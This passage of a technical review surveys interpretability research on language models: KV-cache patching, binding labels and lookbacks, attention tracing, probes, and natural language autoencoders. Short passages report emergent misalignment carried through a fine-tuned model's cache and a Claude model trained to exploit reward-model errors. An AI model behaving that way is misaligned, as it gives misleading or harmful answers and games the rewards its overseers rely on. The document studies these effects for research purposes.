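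Another test also shows some influence outside the selected notes. In four models, replacing only the notes with those of the opposite conclusion moved the decision by 0.68 to 0.82 of T. Replacing all the other later entries moved it by 0.18 to 0.32 of T, so Li overstates the result in summarizing this second replacement as leaving the decision unchanged.

The result depends on the task. For rules that needed two lookups, and for more conversational prompts, replacing the detail's own entry still recovered at most about 5 per cent. But when the model only had to look up an attribute and repeat it almost word for word, replacing that entry recovered between 25 and 63 per cent. In such a case the model has little to work out in advance, and the last position can copy the word from its source.

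Prompt layout may also matter. In Llama-3.1-70B, Li edited a fact in an assistant's block of user memory, which sits just before the question. Replacing the fact's own entry recovered 55 per cent of the change, and also recomputing 16 later tokens raised this to 84 per cent. Li describes this as the same mechanism, but the fact's own entry accounted for more than half of the effect here and almost none in the smaller models. The 70B model may read facts more directly from their own entries, or a fact this near the end of the prompt may have fewer tokens after it that could store a conclusion.

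### Small changes at distant positions

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used less artificial prompts in *PatchKV*, editing passages in the middle of long prompts. They compared the stored values of the unchanged tokens that followed the edit with the values from a fresh run. The cosine similarity between old and new values was 0.68 to 0.75 just after the edit in their three models, and 0.97 to 0.99 at the far end of the prompt.

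A stored state far from an edit can change very little and still affect the output if later tokens attend to it heavily. When Yang and colleagues recomputed only the entries near the edit, the models produced exactly the same continuation as a fresh run in 81 to 87 per cent of cases. The figure rose to 95 to 97 per cent when they also recomputed the few distant blocks of tokens that received the most attention. Recomputing the same number of random blocks instead added at most 3 points.

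This agrees with Li's finding that unchanged tokens retain the effects of a passage that is no longer in the prompt. It doesn't show whether those tokens contain conclusions, because an outdated copy of a fact would have the same effect.

### Recomputing the cache from the residual stream

If the cache contains conclusions, one might suspect that it is a separate memory. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, show that it isn't. In the notation used so far, with the weights written first, the entry of position i in block ℓ is

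k(i, ℓ) = R(i) · W_k · norm(x(i, ℓ−1))

v(i, ℓ) = W_v · norm(x(i, ℓ−1))

where W_k and W_v are fixed matrices, norm rescales the state and R(i) is a rotation that encodes the position. The researchers recorded the state entering every block, recomputed the keys and values from it, and compared them with the cache. The difference was exactly zero in five models. In the sixth, Gemma 3-4B, the values matched everywhere, but the keys did not match in the 29 of 34 layers that use sliding-window attention, which requires a different position index.

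Qasim and colleagues also copied states from "What is the capital of Australia?" into a run on "What language is spoken in France?". At every layer of two small models, the next-token probabilities became exactly those of the Australia prompt. They conclude that the residual stream is a complete state at every depth.

That conclusion applies to whole rows, since their definition of a complete state includes the states of all positions at a layer. The copying must have covered all positions too, because both questions end in the same question mark, and copying only the last position at layer 0 would have changed nothing. Each patch was therefore a complete cut, so its effect had to equal T.

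The equations imply much less for a single position. The state at one cell determines that position's key and value in the next block, but not in the blocks above that, because the position reads from other columns on the way up. The state also doesn't contain what those other columns pass directly to the last position.

Qasim and colleagues sometimes claim more than their equations support. They propose to save memory by storing one state vector per token and recomputing the keys and values of all layers from it, which in Gemma 3-4B would take 5 KB per token instead of 136 KB. But the equations require the state entering each block, and those 34 vectors would take 170 KB, more than the cache itself. One vector per token is enough only if the vectors form a row and the model reruns all the blocks above that row for all tokens together. Even then, a row at layer 15 cannot restore the cache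 entries of the blocks below it, so it is not a cut for later tokens. Only a row at layer 0 restores the entire cache, and storing that row amounts to storing the text.

### When the source leaves the cache

Li replaced a source and found that the model did not use the replacement. A stricter test is to delete the source and see whether the model can still answer. In *sliding-window inference*, the cache keeps only the entries for the W most recent positions. These entries still contain any information they received from earlier tokens whose own entries have been dropped.

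In *Thinking Outside the Box*, DeLise and Cromelin (2026) imposed a window of 512 positions on five models. Each prompt gave a secret code, continued with filler text and then asked for the code. The researchers compared the scores of four possible answers, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

All five models were right every time when the code was the oldest entry the last position could still read. When the code was one place further back and the last position could no longer read it, accuracy was 32 per cent for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 47 for Qwen2.5-3B, 82 for Llama-3.1-8B, 97 for Mistral-7B and 100 for Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model from Meta. The Qwen models had apparently depended on reading the code directly, much as Li's models did when they only had to repeat an attribute. In the other three, some later column must also have held the code.

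At such short distances, that column may be part of the question. "Question: What is the secret code? Answer:" takes up roughly ten tokens, and when the last of them can no longer read the code, the one before it still can. The model may therefore have retrieved the code in response to the question and then passed it forward a few positions.

Another experiment rules out this possibility. DeLise and Cromelin put the code 32 to 256 positions outside the final window, so it had left the cache before the question began. The prompt first explained that the code would follow a certain marker, then presented the marker and code later. With less than a full window of filler between the explanation and the code, Muse Glimmer was right in 95.4 per cent of trials and Mistral in 54.2 per cent. With 512 or more tokens of filler, they were still right in 62.9 and 39.9 per cent, while the other three models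 were close to chance.

Information can survive in this way only for a limited distance. An attention read can go back W−1 positions, and each read takes the information up at least one layer, so a model with L layers can reach back at most

L × (W − 1)

positions. For the 32 blocks of Llama-3.1-8B this is 16,352 tokens. The models that did well come nowhere near their limit in these tests, and the others lose the code almost at once. Both successful models have sliding-window attention in their original design, which may have taught them to pass information along, but they differ from the rest in many other ways. The experiments measure only answers, so they do not identify the columns that held the code.

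In a test with a longer introduction to the code, the window still held the code but had lost much of the introduction. Average accuracy was 95.8 per cent with the stored entries, but only 40.2 per cent when the models processed the last 512 tokens afresh. The stored entry for the code therefore reflected both the code and the earlier words that had marked it as the secret.

### The cache as the last bottleneck

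Unlike these results, which concern a few positions, a theorem in *Bottlenecked Transformers* (Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues, 2025) covers the whole cache. The paper calls a cut a bottleneck. One bottleneck is deeper than another if it depends on the input only through the other, and the deepest is the *terminal bottleneck*. The input is the text so far, and the output is the model's whole next reasoning step, which may be many tokens long. The theorem states that the terminal bottleneck consists of the keys and values of all positions at all layers, together with the readout.

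The readout determines the first new token, and the cache is the only link between the earlier text and the tokens after that. This follows from the architecture if the same model continues from the cache, nothing rewrites the cache, and no other memory or copy of the prompt is available.

The claim that no deeper bottleneck exists is harder to prove. Oomerjee and colleagues argue that the model conditions on the entire cache, that training makes the cache contain everything needed for prediction, and that no further processing changes it. But a model may never use some of the entries, in which case a smaller set would be enough for the same continuation. In the arithmetic task, for example, sixteen reads were enough for a single token. The theorem is therefore safest as a claim about the architecture, that no smaller part of the cache is certain to be enough for every prompt and continuation.

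The word "bottleneck" also wrongly suggests that the cache is narrow. Oomerjee and colleagues themselves argue that ordinary training favours a cache that preserves as much of the input as possible. They added a second network that rewrites parts of the cache after each line of reasoning, which improved accuracy on most of their mathematics tests. On a set of simple word problems, Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy rose from 38 to 44.6 per cent. These results show that rewriting the cache can help, but they don't test the theorem's claim about the last bottleneck.

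### Measuring whole answers

A replaced cache stays in place while the model writes, so it can affect the whole answer. In Li's experiments with Qwen3-8B, replacing the changed detail's own entry never produced the right decision when the model had to answer immediately, but always did when it could reason in writing first. A single-token measurement would therefore have been misleading. In one recorded run, the model needed 926 tokens of reasoning after the replacement, compared with 249 after a fresh prefill.

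Each generated token can attend to the new entry, and once the reasoning mentions the new role, later tokens can attend to that mention as well. The cache still contains entries that reflect the old role, but the newer text contradicts them. A patching experiment that stopped at the first generated token would have found that the detail's entry had no influence.

Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, scored complete answers. They fine-tuned three models on twelve narrow tasks with LoRA, a method that trains small additions to otherwise fixed weights. They then had the original model generate its answer from the fine-tuned model's cache, and the fine-tuned model generate its answer from the original model's cache. They sampled 20 answers for each prompt.

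When given the fine-tuned model's cache, the original model mostly picked up habits such as replying in German. It also partly picked up emergent misalignment, in which training on one kind of bad advice makes a model behave badly more generally. Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 7.2 per cent of the time after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, and never before it. With the fine-tuned model's cache for both the prompt and the answer so far, the original model gave misaligned answers 4.8 per cent of the time. Skills such as extracting records into a fixed format generally did not transfer, so they seem to require the new weights while the model is writing.

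A few positions accounted for much of the effect. Including the last token of the prompt made a substantial difference for misalignment and similar tendencies. Other influential positions were in the system prompt (the standing instructions before the user's message) and among the fixed markers that separate messages. These tokens were the same in every training example, and Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning taught the models to store the behaviour there.

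The identity G = T doesn't apply to this experiment, even when the replacement covers the entire cache, because the two runs use different weights. One model reads keys and values that another computed. The answers usually remained coherent, but when the fine-tuned models parsed sentences from the original models' cache, 17 to 41 per cent of the answers ended in endless repetition. A drop in performance on that task therefore doesn't show that the skill was stored in the cache, since the mismatch between the models could have caused it alone.

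## Experiments on tasks where tokens must be matched to one another

Most states in the experiments so far carried content, such as a country, a customer's role or a decision. A state can also matter because it matches another state. Attention compares queries with keys, so the last position may contain only a *pointer*, roughly "whatever goes with the second person". The answer then depends on which earlier token has the matching label.

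### Labels that tie a person to a country

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied how models keep track of which items in a prompt belong together. In a typical prompt, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the question is which city Bob lives in. Both countries are in the prompt, so to answer "Bangkok" the model needs some record that Thailand belongs with Bob.

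The main experiments, on Meta's LLaMA-30B, replaced a token's column at every layer with a column from another story and left the original story's other columns unchanged. This has the same effect as replacing one cache entry before the model processes the question. If the other story begins "Carol lives in the capital city of Italy" and its "Italy" column replaces the "France" column, the model answers "Rome" for Alice and still answers "Bangkok" for Bob. If the "Carol" column also replaces the "Alice" column, the model answers "Rome" for Carol and has no clear preference among answers when asked about Alice.

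In Li's refund task, replacing the entry for a detail hardly changed the decision, because later entries already held the conclusion. Here the question comes after the story, so no entry in the story can contain the answer to that particular question.

The replacements don't show how the model finds the right country. It might use position, since "Thailand" comes shortly after "Bob", or it might use a label that both tokens carry. To find out which, Feng and Steinhardt changed the rotation that encodes each token's position, without changing the states. They moved the two names past each other until they had traded places. A model that relied on position would have swapped its answers, but the probabilities hardly changed. Moving the countries had a small effect, which favoured whichever country seemed to come later, regardless of the question. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a bias and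 correct for it when they compute accuracy.

They then tested whether the label is simply a vector added to the state:

x = f(word) + b(k)

where k is 1 for the first pair and 2 for the second. Averaging over 500 samples gave them an estimate of b(2) − b(1) for the countries, and another for the names. Adding this difference to the "France" state and subtracting it from the "Thailand" state should exchange the two labels and leave the words alone. The table shows how often the model still answered according to the original story.

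| Labels exchanged | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| People only | 0% | 1% |
| Countries and people | 97% | 99% |

Exchanging the labels on one side made the model place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Exchanging them on both sides restored the original pairs, so the pairing depends on whether the labels match. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

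The labels seem to record order. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) describes a subspace of the states that mainly encodes whether an item came first, second and so on, and reports that editing this subspace changes which items the model pairs. Feng and Steinhardt's position test is compatible with this, because the model can record the order in the labels while it processes the story and later compare the labels without using the positions again.

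Labels also carry over between tasks. In prompts with three pairs, where guessing gives 33 per cent accuracy, Feng and Steinhardt erased the labels and inserted differences measured elsewhere. Accuracy was 71 per cent with labels from a task about coloured shapes and 88 per cent with labels from the original task.

Multiple-choice questions were an exception. When a prompt listed options such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive" before a movie review, Tulu, a 13-billion-parameter model, stored the letter and the option together. It was almost enough to reverse the answer to copy in the states at "ative" and the following space from a prompt with the letters reversed. Those tokens were the same in both prompts, so their columns must have contained the letter itself, or something equivalent, and not just a label for the option's place in the list.

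### A worked example with two people and two objects

An example of a base prompt is "Ann took the lamp. Ben took the coin. Ben took the". The source prompt swaps the first two sentences: "Ben took the coin. Ann took the lamp. Ben took the". The right answer to both is "coin".

Suppose that at some layer each object's state contains its word and a label for its place in the order. The last position contains a pointer with the number of the pair it needs, but does not yet contain the object, and the answer depends only on this information. The researcher copies states between matching words, so the source state for "lamp" replaces the state for "lamp" in the base prompt, even though the two positions differ.

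| States copied into the base run | Pointer | Label on "lamp" | Label on "coin" | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 2 | coin |
| Pointer only | 1 | 1 | 2 | lamp |
| Labels only | 2 | 2 | 1 | lamp |
| Pointer and labels | 1 | 2 | 1 | coin |

T is zero because both prompts have the same answer, but copying either the pointer alone or the labels alone reverses the answer. An experiment that used only pairs of prompts with different answers would have excluded this pair.

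The arithmetic of attention shows why. Write p for the pointer and l for a label, with −1 standing for pair 1 and +1 for pair 2, and let the head's score for an object be

s = β · p · l

where β is a positive number. The matching object scores β and the other one −β, so the softmax gives the match a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−2β)), or about 98 per cent if β is 2. Changing the sign of p reverses the preference. Changing the signs of both labels does the same. Changing all three signs leaves every product as it was. If the researcher copies only the state at "coin", both objects have label 1 while the pointer is 2, and the head gives each half its attention. Feng and Steinhardt saw something similar when they gave two pairs nearly the same label, and accuracy fell to about 50 per cent.

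An accurate description of the last position's state would be "the object in pair 2". This refers to the coin in the base run and the lamp after the labels are swapped, and it would refer to something else in another story. An accurate description of the state at "coin" would be "a coin, in pair 2", which remains true when the pointer is 1 and the answer is "lamp". To predict the answer, a reader needs both descriptions and must know that a head compares the two states.

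### Lookbacks in stories about beliefs

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which the same structure appears twice in a row. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. Carla believes the cup contains coffee, but she didn't see Bob fill the bottle, so the right answer about what she believes it holds is "unknown". Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the main model in the study, was right about 95 per cent of the time, whereas the 8B version was right 35 per cent of the time.

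Prakash and colleagues call the mechanism a *lookback*. The model copies one piece of reference information, such as "character 2", to two places. One copy, the *address*, is in an earlier token's state, alongside a *payload* of information that the model may need later. The other copy, the *pointer*, is in a later token's state. When the query made from the pointer matches the key made from the address, attention copies the payload to the later token's state.

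By their account, the question "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" takes two lookbacks.

1. The state at "coffee" contains the address "character 2, object 2" and the payload "drink 2". The last position receives a matching pointer by way of "Carla" and "cup" in the question, and reads "drink 2".
2. "Drink 2" now acts as a pointer. It matches the same label in the state at "coffee", and this time the payload is the word "coffee".

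They wrote this hypothesis as a short program and used it to predict the answer after each exchange of states. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of cases in which the language model then gives the predicted answer. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories, and the model had answered correctly on every story.

The most informative test copied only the state at the last token, a colon. In the source story, Carla comes first and her cup contains tea. Copying the state above layer 56 made the model answer "tea" in all 80 cases. Copying it from any layer between 34 and 52 gave "beer", which neither story alone would produce. A copied pointer to drink 1 could explain this answer, because drink 1 in the base story is beer, but a copied word could not. Patching experiments that track only the two runs' own answers, "coffee" and "tea", would have missed this effect.

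| States copied in Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Layers where the prediction held | Answer after copying |
|---|---|---|
| Characters and containers, with the drinks' states held fixed | 20–34 | The other drink in the base story |
| Both drinks | 33–38 | The other drink in the base story |
| Last token | 34–52 | The other drink in the base story |
| Last token | Above 56 | The drink from the source story |

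The condition in the first row is essential, because when the researchers let the model recompute the drinks' states, the new reference information reached both the address and the pointer. The two still matched, and the answer mostly stayed the same. This corresponds to the case in the worked example where the researcher copies everything.

Prakash and colleagues also copied only a small learned part of each state. A part trained to produce the predicted answer may have an effect that the whole state lacks, but copying the whole state gave the same results here. They found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, where they copied only whole states.

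Some stories added a sentence saying that one character could see the other's actions. Copying that sentence's states from a story with the opposite condition changed the answer when the copy was made between layers 10 and 23. Copying the states of the question and answer tokens changed it only after layer 31. Between layers 23 and 31, neither copy changed the answer alone, but making both did. Prakash and colleagues infer that each copy alone leaves a pointer without a matching address.

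These cells have an effect only in combination, although the inference is weaker than the one from "beer". The joint copy covers nearly every column that could carry the new condition, so the architecture almost guarantees its success. The failure of each half is more informative, but it could also occur if the model moved the information in several parts and had moved only some of them by layer 24. A knockout experiment left Prakash and colleagues unsure what the payload is, but they suspect that it identifies the observed character.

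### What frozen attention patterns leave out

A method that records only the content moving between tokens will miss pointers. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) draw *attribution graphs*, which show how interpretable features in a model influence one another and the output on a particular prompt. They freeze the attention patterns, treating the attention weights as constants, so that these influences add up exactly.

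The consequence is easy to see for a single head. Its output is the sum of a(j) · v(j) over positions j, where a is the attention weight and v the value. For a small change,

Δ(output) = Σ a(j) · Δv(j) + Σ v(j) · Δa(j)

The first sum covers changes in the content at the positions the head reads, and the second covers changes in which positions it reads. Freezing the attention patterns removes the second sum.

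In the example with Ann and Ben, the pointer affects only the attention weights, so the graph would show a strong connection from "coin" in the story to "coin" in the answer and no connection from the pointer to either, even though replacing the pointer changes the answer. The connection is real, but the graph would look the same if the head had read "coin" because it was the last object mentioned. A check that holds attention weights fixed, like the one Tanyel and Ayvaz used on learned directions, has the same limitation, because it would remove the effect of a genuine pointer along with any artefact.

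Ameisen and colleagues say this problem makes their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts. One of their examples is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph shows that the completion came from the earlier "Sally", but it leaves out the interesting fact that the earlier "Sally" followed "Aunt", as the answer must.

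Another example is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to the tokens around option B but doesn't show how the model picked out 1945. Ameisen and colleagues mention binding labels as a possible explanation for part of this path.

### Explaining why a position was read

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part. Queries and keys are linear in the states they come from. If each state is a sum of features, a constant bias and an unexplained remainder, a head's score before the softmax therefore splits exactly into a sum over pairs:

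s = Σ u(i)ᵀ · W · w(j)

where u(i) runs over the parts of the state at the reading position, w(j) runs over the parts of the state being read, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. A large term identifies two features that together draw attention to a position. This is the form a match between a pointer and a label would take.

In the Aunt Sally example, the important heads combine a general preference for names with a match between "name of an aunt or uncle" features at both positions. Other heads had already copied the information about "Aunt" to "Sally" by matching a first name with the title before it. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally" in the key calculation of selected heads, without changing the content those heads copy. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

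They had to intervene on about 3 to 10 per cent of all heads to get this result, but on fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the remaining heads. They suspect that unfrozen heads compensate by attending to "Sally" themselves.

In the question about World War II, features for "correct answer" at the tokens of option B cause attention heads to attend to that option. Suppressing these features at option B and adding them at another option changed the model's answer. The heads match a general query for a correct answer to a token marked as correct, without needing a label for the option's position in the list.

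Two studies give similar explanations of how models produce opposites. Kamath and colleagues find "opposite" features on the query side of the relevant heads when Haiku completes the French for "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand". Suppressing these features makes the model predict "petit" or its French synonyms. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) traces a head that reads a word for "large" to produce its opposite, and also finds features for contrast among those that contribute to the query.

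Explaining one score does not by itself explain an attention pattern, because the pattern depends on how the scores compare. In the worked example, the head reads "coin", which scores β, only because "lamp" scores lower. Kamath and colleagues compute the terms for every position, but they have no automatic way to identify which terms keep attention away from the alternatives. Their formula also leaves out the rotation that many models use to encode position.

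*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) includes that rotation and splits the head's weights, instead of the states, into parts. The score is again a sum over pairs, and each pair combines one part of the query weights with one part of the key weights. A researcher can plot each pair's contribution across the whole prompt.

Other methods look for the few dimensions through which a query and a key interact. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, identify low-dimensional signals that some components write into tokens and that cause a later head to attend to those tokens. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) reports such subspaces for semantic categories and for binding. That result concerns the query-key comparison itself, whereas both Feng and Steinhardt and the team of Prakash and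 colleagues changed whole states, or parts of them, and inferred the comparison from the model's answers.

### Longer lists and changing situations

The order labels "first" and "second" are enough to tell two people apart. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tests prompts with more groups of related words. Finding a group by its place in the order becomes noisy and unreliable in the middle of the list, and models supplement it with two other mechanisms. The *lexical* mechanism finds the group that contains the word in the question. If the prompt includes "Ann loves pie" and the question is "Who loves pie?", it finds the group with "pie" and returns "Ann". The *reflexive* mechanism uses a pointer that comes from "Ann" itself and leads back to that token. Changing only the order labels in a long list could therefore have little effect, even if the model matched tokens correctly in other ways.

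*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tests models on situations that change, using prompts in which someone adds objects to boxes, removes them or moves them. The models gather the relevant information from many earlier positions in parallel once the question makes clear which box matters, and don't seem to update a record of each box as the text goes on. If a box held a peach and later received a watch, the model must name both, and the researchers hypothesise that it finds the watch by a lookback like the one that finds the peach. Removal needs some further mechanism, because copying every object that the text mentions with a box would give a wrong answer once someone took an object out.

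*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) describes pointers that a model uses more than once. Given an image with stars in panels 1 and 3, a vision-language model has to list the letters in those panels, W and L. Some attention heads write pointers to both panels at the word "star", and others carry these pointers to the colon before the answer, where the model selects panel 1 and reads W. The same two pointers are available at the comma after W, but a separate record of progress leads the model to select panel 3 and read L. Because the pointers are the same at both positions, even a full description of them would not determine which letter comes next.

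*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), a study of stories about belief and reality, also complicates the account by Prakash and colleagues, on which it builds. It distinguishes a slot that holds the value from a router that selects between a character's belief and the facts, and it reports a route that reaches the same slot without any lookback. The router may correspond to the source of Prakash and colleagues' pointer, but the experiments changed the state from which the model computes the query, not the match between query and key. The paper lists testing that match as the next step.

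All the tests of lookbacks depend on knowing in advance which token plays which role. Prakash and colleagues wrote their own stories because existing benchmarks rarely allow a researcher to change one element while keeping the rest coherent. They could repeat only some of the experiments on BigToM, one such benchmark. The pointer at the last token appeared in nearly the same layers as before, 33 to 51, but in a substantially different subspace. A detector trained on the constructed stories might therefore miss the pointer in other text.

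Prakash and colleagues also studied only models that answered more than 80 per cent of the questions correctly, and only stories that those models got right. With three characters, three containers and three drinks, none of the three models consistently solved the questions that depended on who could see whom. All three solved the simpler questions, but they checked the mechanism only in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, where both lookbacks appeared again. In a novel or a long conversation, characters come and go, share names and appear as "she" or "the waiter", so it isn't clear what would count as character 2.

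## Reading a single position: probes and written summaries

In the story about Ann and Ben, a reader who knew only the last position's pointer, "the object in pair 2", could not name the object. Most tools that make internal states readable have this limit because they read one cell at a time. They differ in how much of the cell's content they recover and in whether they output a score, a list of words or a paragraph.

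### Probes and vocabulary lenses

A linear probe multiplies each number in the state h by a fixed weight and adds the results to get a single score, wᵀh. If the score is usually high for true statements and low for false ones, the state carries information about truth. The simplest choice of w is the difference between the average states of the two classes. A better classifier accounts for how much the states vary within each class. Suppose the averages differ by (1, 1), and the two numbers vary independently within each class, with variances of 1 and 9. Dividing each difference by its variance gives the *Fisher discriminant*, (1, 1/9), which puts much less weight on the noisier second number.

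Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two in three models from different families. They used each direction both to detect a concept and to *steer*, which means adding the direction to the state to change the model's behaviour. They kept the side effect on unrelated text constant. For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for detection differed from the best direction for steering in all three models, and the best directions for steering were closer to the simple difference of averages. In the two-number example, steering along (1, 1/9) hardly changes the second number, although later blocks may respond to it.

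A vocabulary lens needs no labelled examples. The logit lens often gives meaningless words in earlier layers, because those layers represent information differently from the last one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* corrects for this with the *Jacobian lens*. For each layer ℓ, it computes the matrix

J(ℓ) = E[ ∂x(t′, L) / ∂x(t, ℓ) ]

where the average E runs over a thousand prompts, over positions t, and over t′, which is t or any later position. Multiplying a state by J(ℓ) estimates its usual contribution to the top row, and the output matrix then turns this into a score for each token. The highest-scoring tokens are words that the state tends to make the model produce, immediately or later on.

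The average includes effects on later positions, but it doesn't show whether any later position in this particular prompt reads the state. Two identical states get identical lists, even if later positions attend to one and not the other.

The lens also reads out only single tokens. In an example from Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, it shows "black" for a state that represents "black hole". They use such fragments to generate candidate phrases and compare each candidate with the state. On prompts that only hint at an intermediate concept, this method put the right phrase in the top ten 36.6 per cent of the time with the Jacobian lens and 54.5 per cent with a related lens.

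### From a state to a paragraph and back

An activation oracle answers a researcher's question about a state. The question allows a targeted check, but the oracle can also use it to guess an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by up to 10 per cent. In one case, they asked why a model had responded as it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks, and the oracle gave a made-up reason involving memorable brand names.

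Their *natural language autoencoder* works without a question. Both of its parts start as copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives a fixed prompt containing a placeholder token, whose embedding the researchers replace with the state h. It then writes a description without seeing the text that produced the state. The *reconstructor*, which keeps only the blocks up to the layer of h, reads the description, and a learned linear map with an offset turns its state at the last token into an estimate ĥ. Training minimises the average squared error,

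loss = E‖h − ĥ‖²

after scaling every state to length 1. The variance explained is

1 − loss / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average state. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

Copies of the model can't do this at first, because the verbaliser has never been given a middle-layer state in place of a word. The researchers therefore began by training both parts on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text up to the chosen token, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions from which the reconstructor could rebuild the state, which raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same training method for its baseline and also reads a single position, at layer 24 of Qwen3-8B.

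The loss does not require a description to be true. Researchers trained an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B on deliberately false summaries, and it scored 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one trained on ordinary summaries. More than 99 per cent of the claims in its descriptions were implausible, as were about 92 per cent of the claims in the ordinary version's descriptions.

A description could also score 0.99 while omitting a direction that determines the answer, if that direction accounts for only 1 per cent of the variance.

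Even a score of 1 would not make the cell a cut, because the description would still cover only h. Replacing a cell's state with a perfect reconstruction changes nothing in the run, whether or not the cell affects the output. Perfect reconstruction therefore shows that the description is complete for that cell, but not how much of the computation passes through it.

### The couplet

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether a description was causally connected to the output by changing a rhyme. They prompted Claude Opus 4.6 for a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Earlier work had found that Claude Haiku 3.5 already represents "rabbit" as a possible ending at the end of the first line. The autoencoder's description of Opus at the newline after that line also gave "rabbit" as the likely ending and included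 scraps of verse that weren't in the prompt.

The researchers edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and the edited versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other to get a direction Δ. They then changed the state x at the newline, at the autoencoder's layer only, to

x + α · ‖x‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

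where α sets the strength. From a strength of about 0.5, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, however, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

They offer three possible reasons for the partial success. The plan may matter most at another layer, it may be spread across tokens, or the reconstructor may have rebuilt it imperfectly. The architecture allows the first two. Tokens in the second line can read the newline's column below the edited layer, where the old plan may already be present. These tokens can also read the columns at "carrot" and "grab it" directly, which an edit at the newline cannot change because they come earlier.

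A stricter version of the experiment gives some evidence of such routes. The researchers replaced the whole newline state with the one rebuilt from the edited description, instead of adding a direction. The rhyme in Opus didn't change. If the plan had reached the second line only through that state, "rabbit" should have disappeared, unless the rebuilt state still contained traces of it. The same replacement in Haiku 3.5, using an autoencoder trained at the layer where the earlier work had located the plan, consistently produced "mouse". The choice of layer or the change of model may explain the difference.

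Because the edited text contained the word "mouse", the steering might have just made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd number, and Opus almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token in the formula and steered only at that token. Odd answers became much more common, although the edit named no number. The behaviour is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

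### How far to trust a description

Descriptions often get details wrong. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were true more often than specific ones. They also ran the autoencoder on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim in the final token's description appeared in the descriptions of the earlier tokens. Recurring claims were more likely to be true.

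This makes sense if neighbouring columns share information about the context while invented details vary from one description to the next. It is also a reason to compare descriptions from several positions. But the researchers could check only claims about the text. A true claim about the model's plans might appear only once if the plan is present at only one position.

They also acknowledge that the verbaliser, itself a language model, may infer things that the state doesn't contain, and that nobody can trace a claim back to a particular part of the state. The summaries also depend on the layer. In a version of Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit known errors in its reward model, summaries from an autoencoder just below the middle layer mentioned those errors as a known phenomenon, while summaries from one at two thirds of the model's depth mentioned only particular biases.

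A description can distinguish a state from others without being informative about it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early experiment by Chalnev, in which descriptions identified the right state among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. But linear probes were better at classifying the same states.

Another concern is that a verbaliser may only be recovering the prompt, which the researcher already has. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compares two older verbalisers with a model that saw only the text. On questions such as which currency a country uses, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 64 per cent from the text alone. A verbaliser that read a single state averaged 38 per cent, and one that read all positions of a layer matched the text-only score of 64 per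 cent. These tests therefore can't show whether a verbaliser reveals anything that the model has added to the prompt.

Intermediate reasoning is a harder test, since it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B about 900 school competition problems and made them answer immediately. They then read the autoencoder's description of the last position before the answer. Some descriptions contained hints of the reasoning. When Gemma had to find the slope of a line through two points, for example, the description included the formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, 2. But few descriptions gave a coherent path to the answer. When Gemma answered wrongly, only about 3 per cent of the descriptions gave even an ambiguous hint of the mistake.

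The verbaliser may also have made up the steps from its best guess at the problem and the answer. When the researchers edited an apparent mistake out of the description and steered with the difference, Gemma corrected 11 of 65 answers, compared with 10 when they steered with a vector from an unrelated problem.

### Four omissions that better descriptions would not fix

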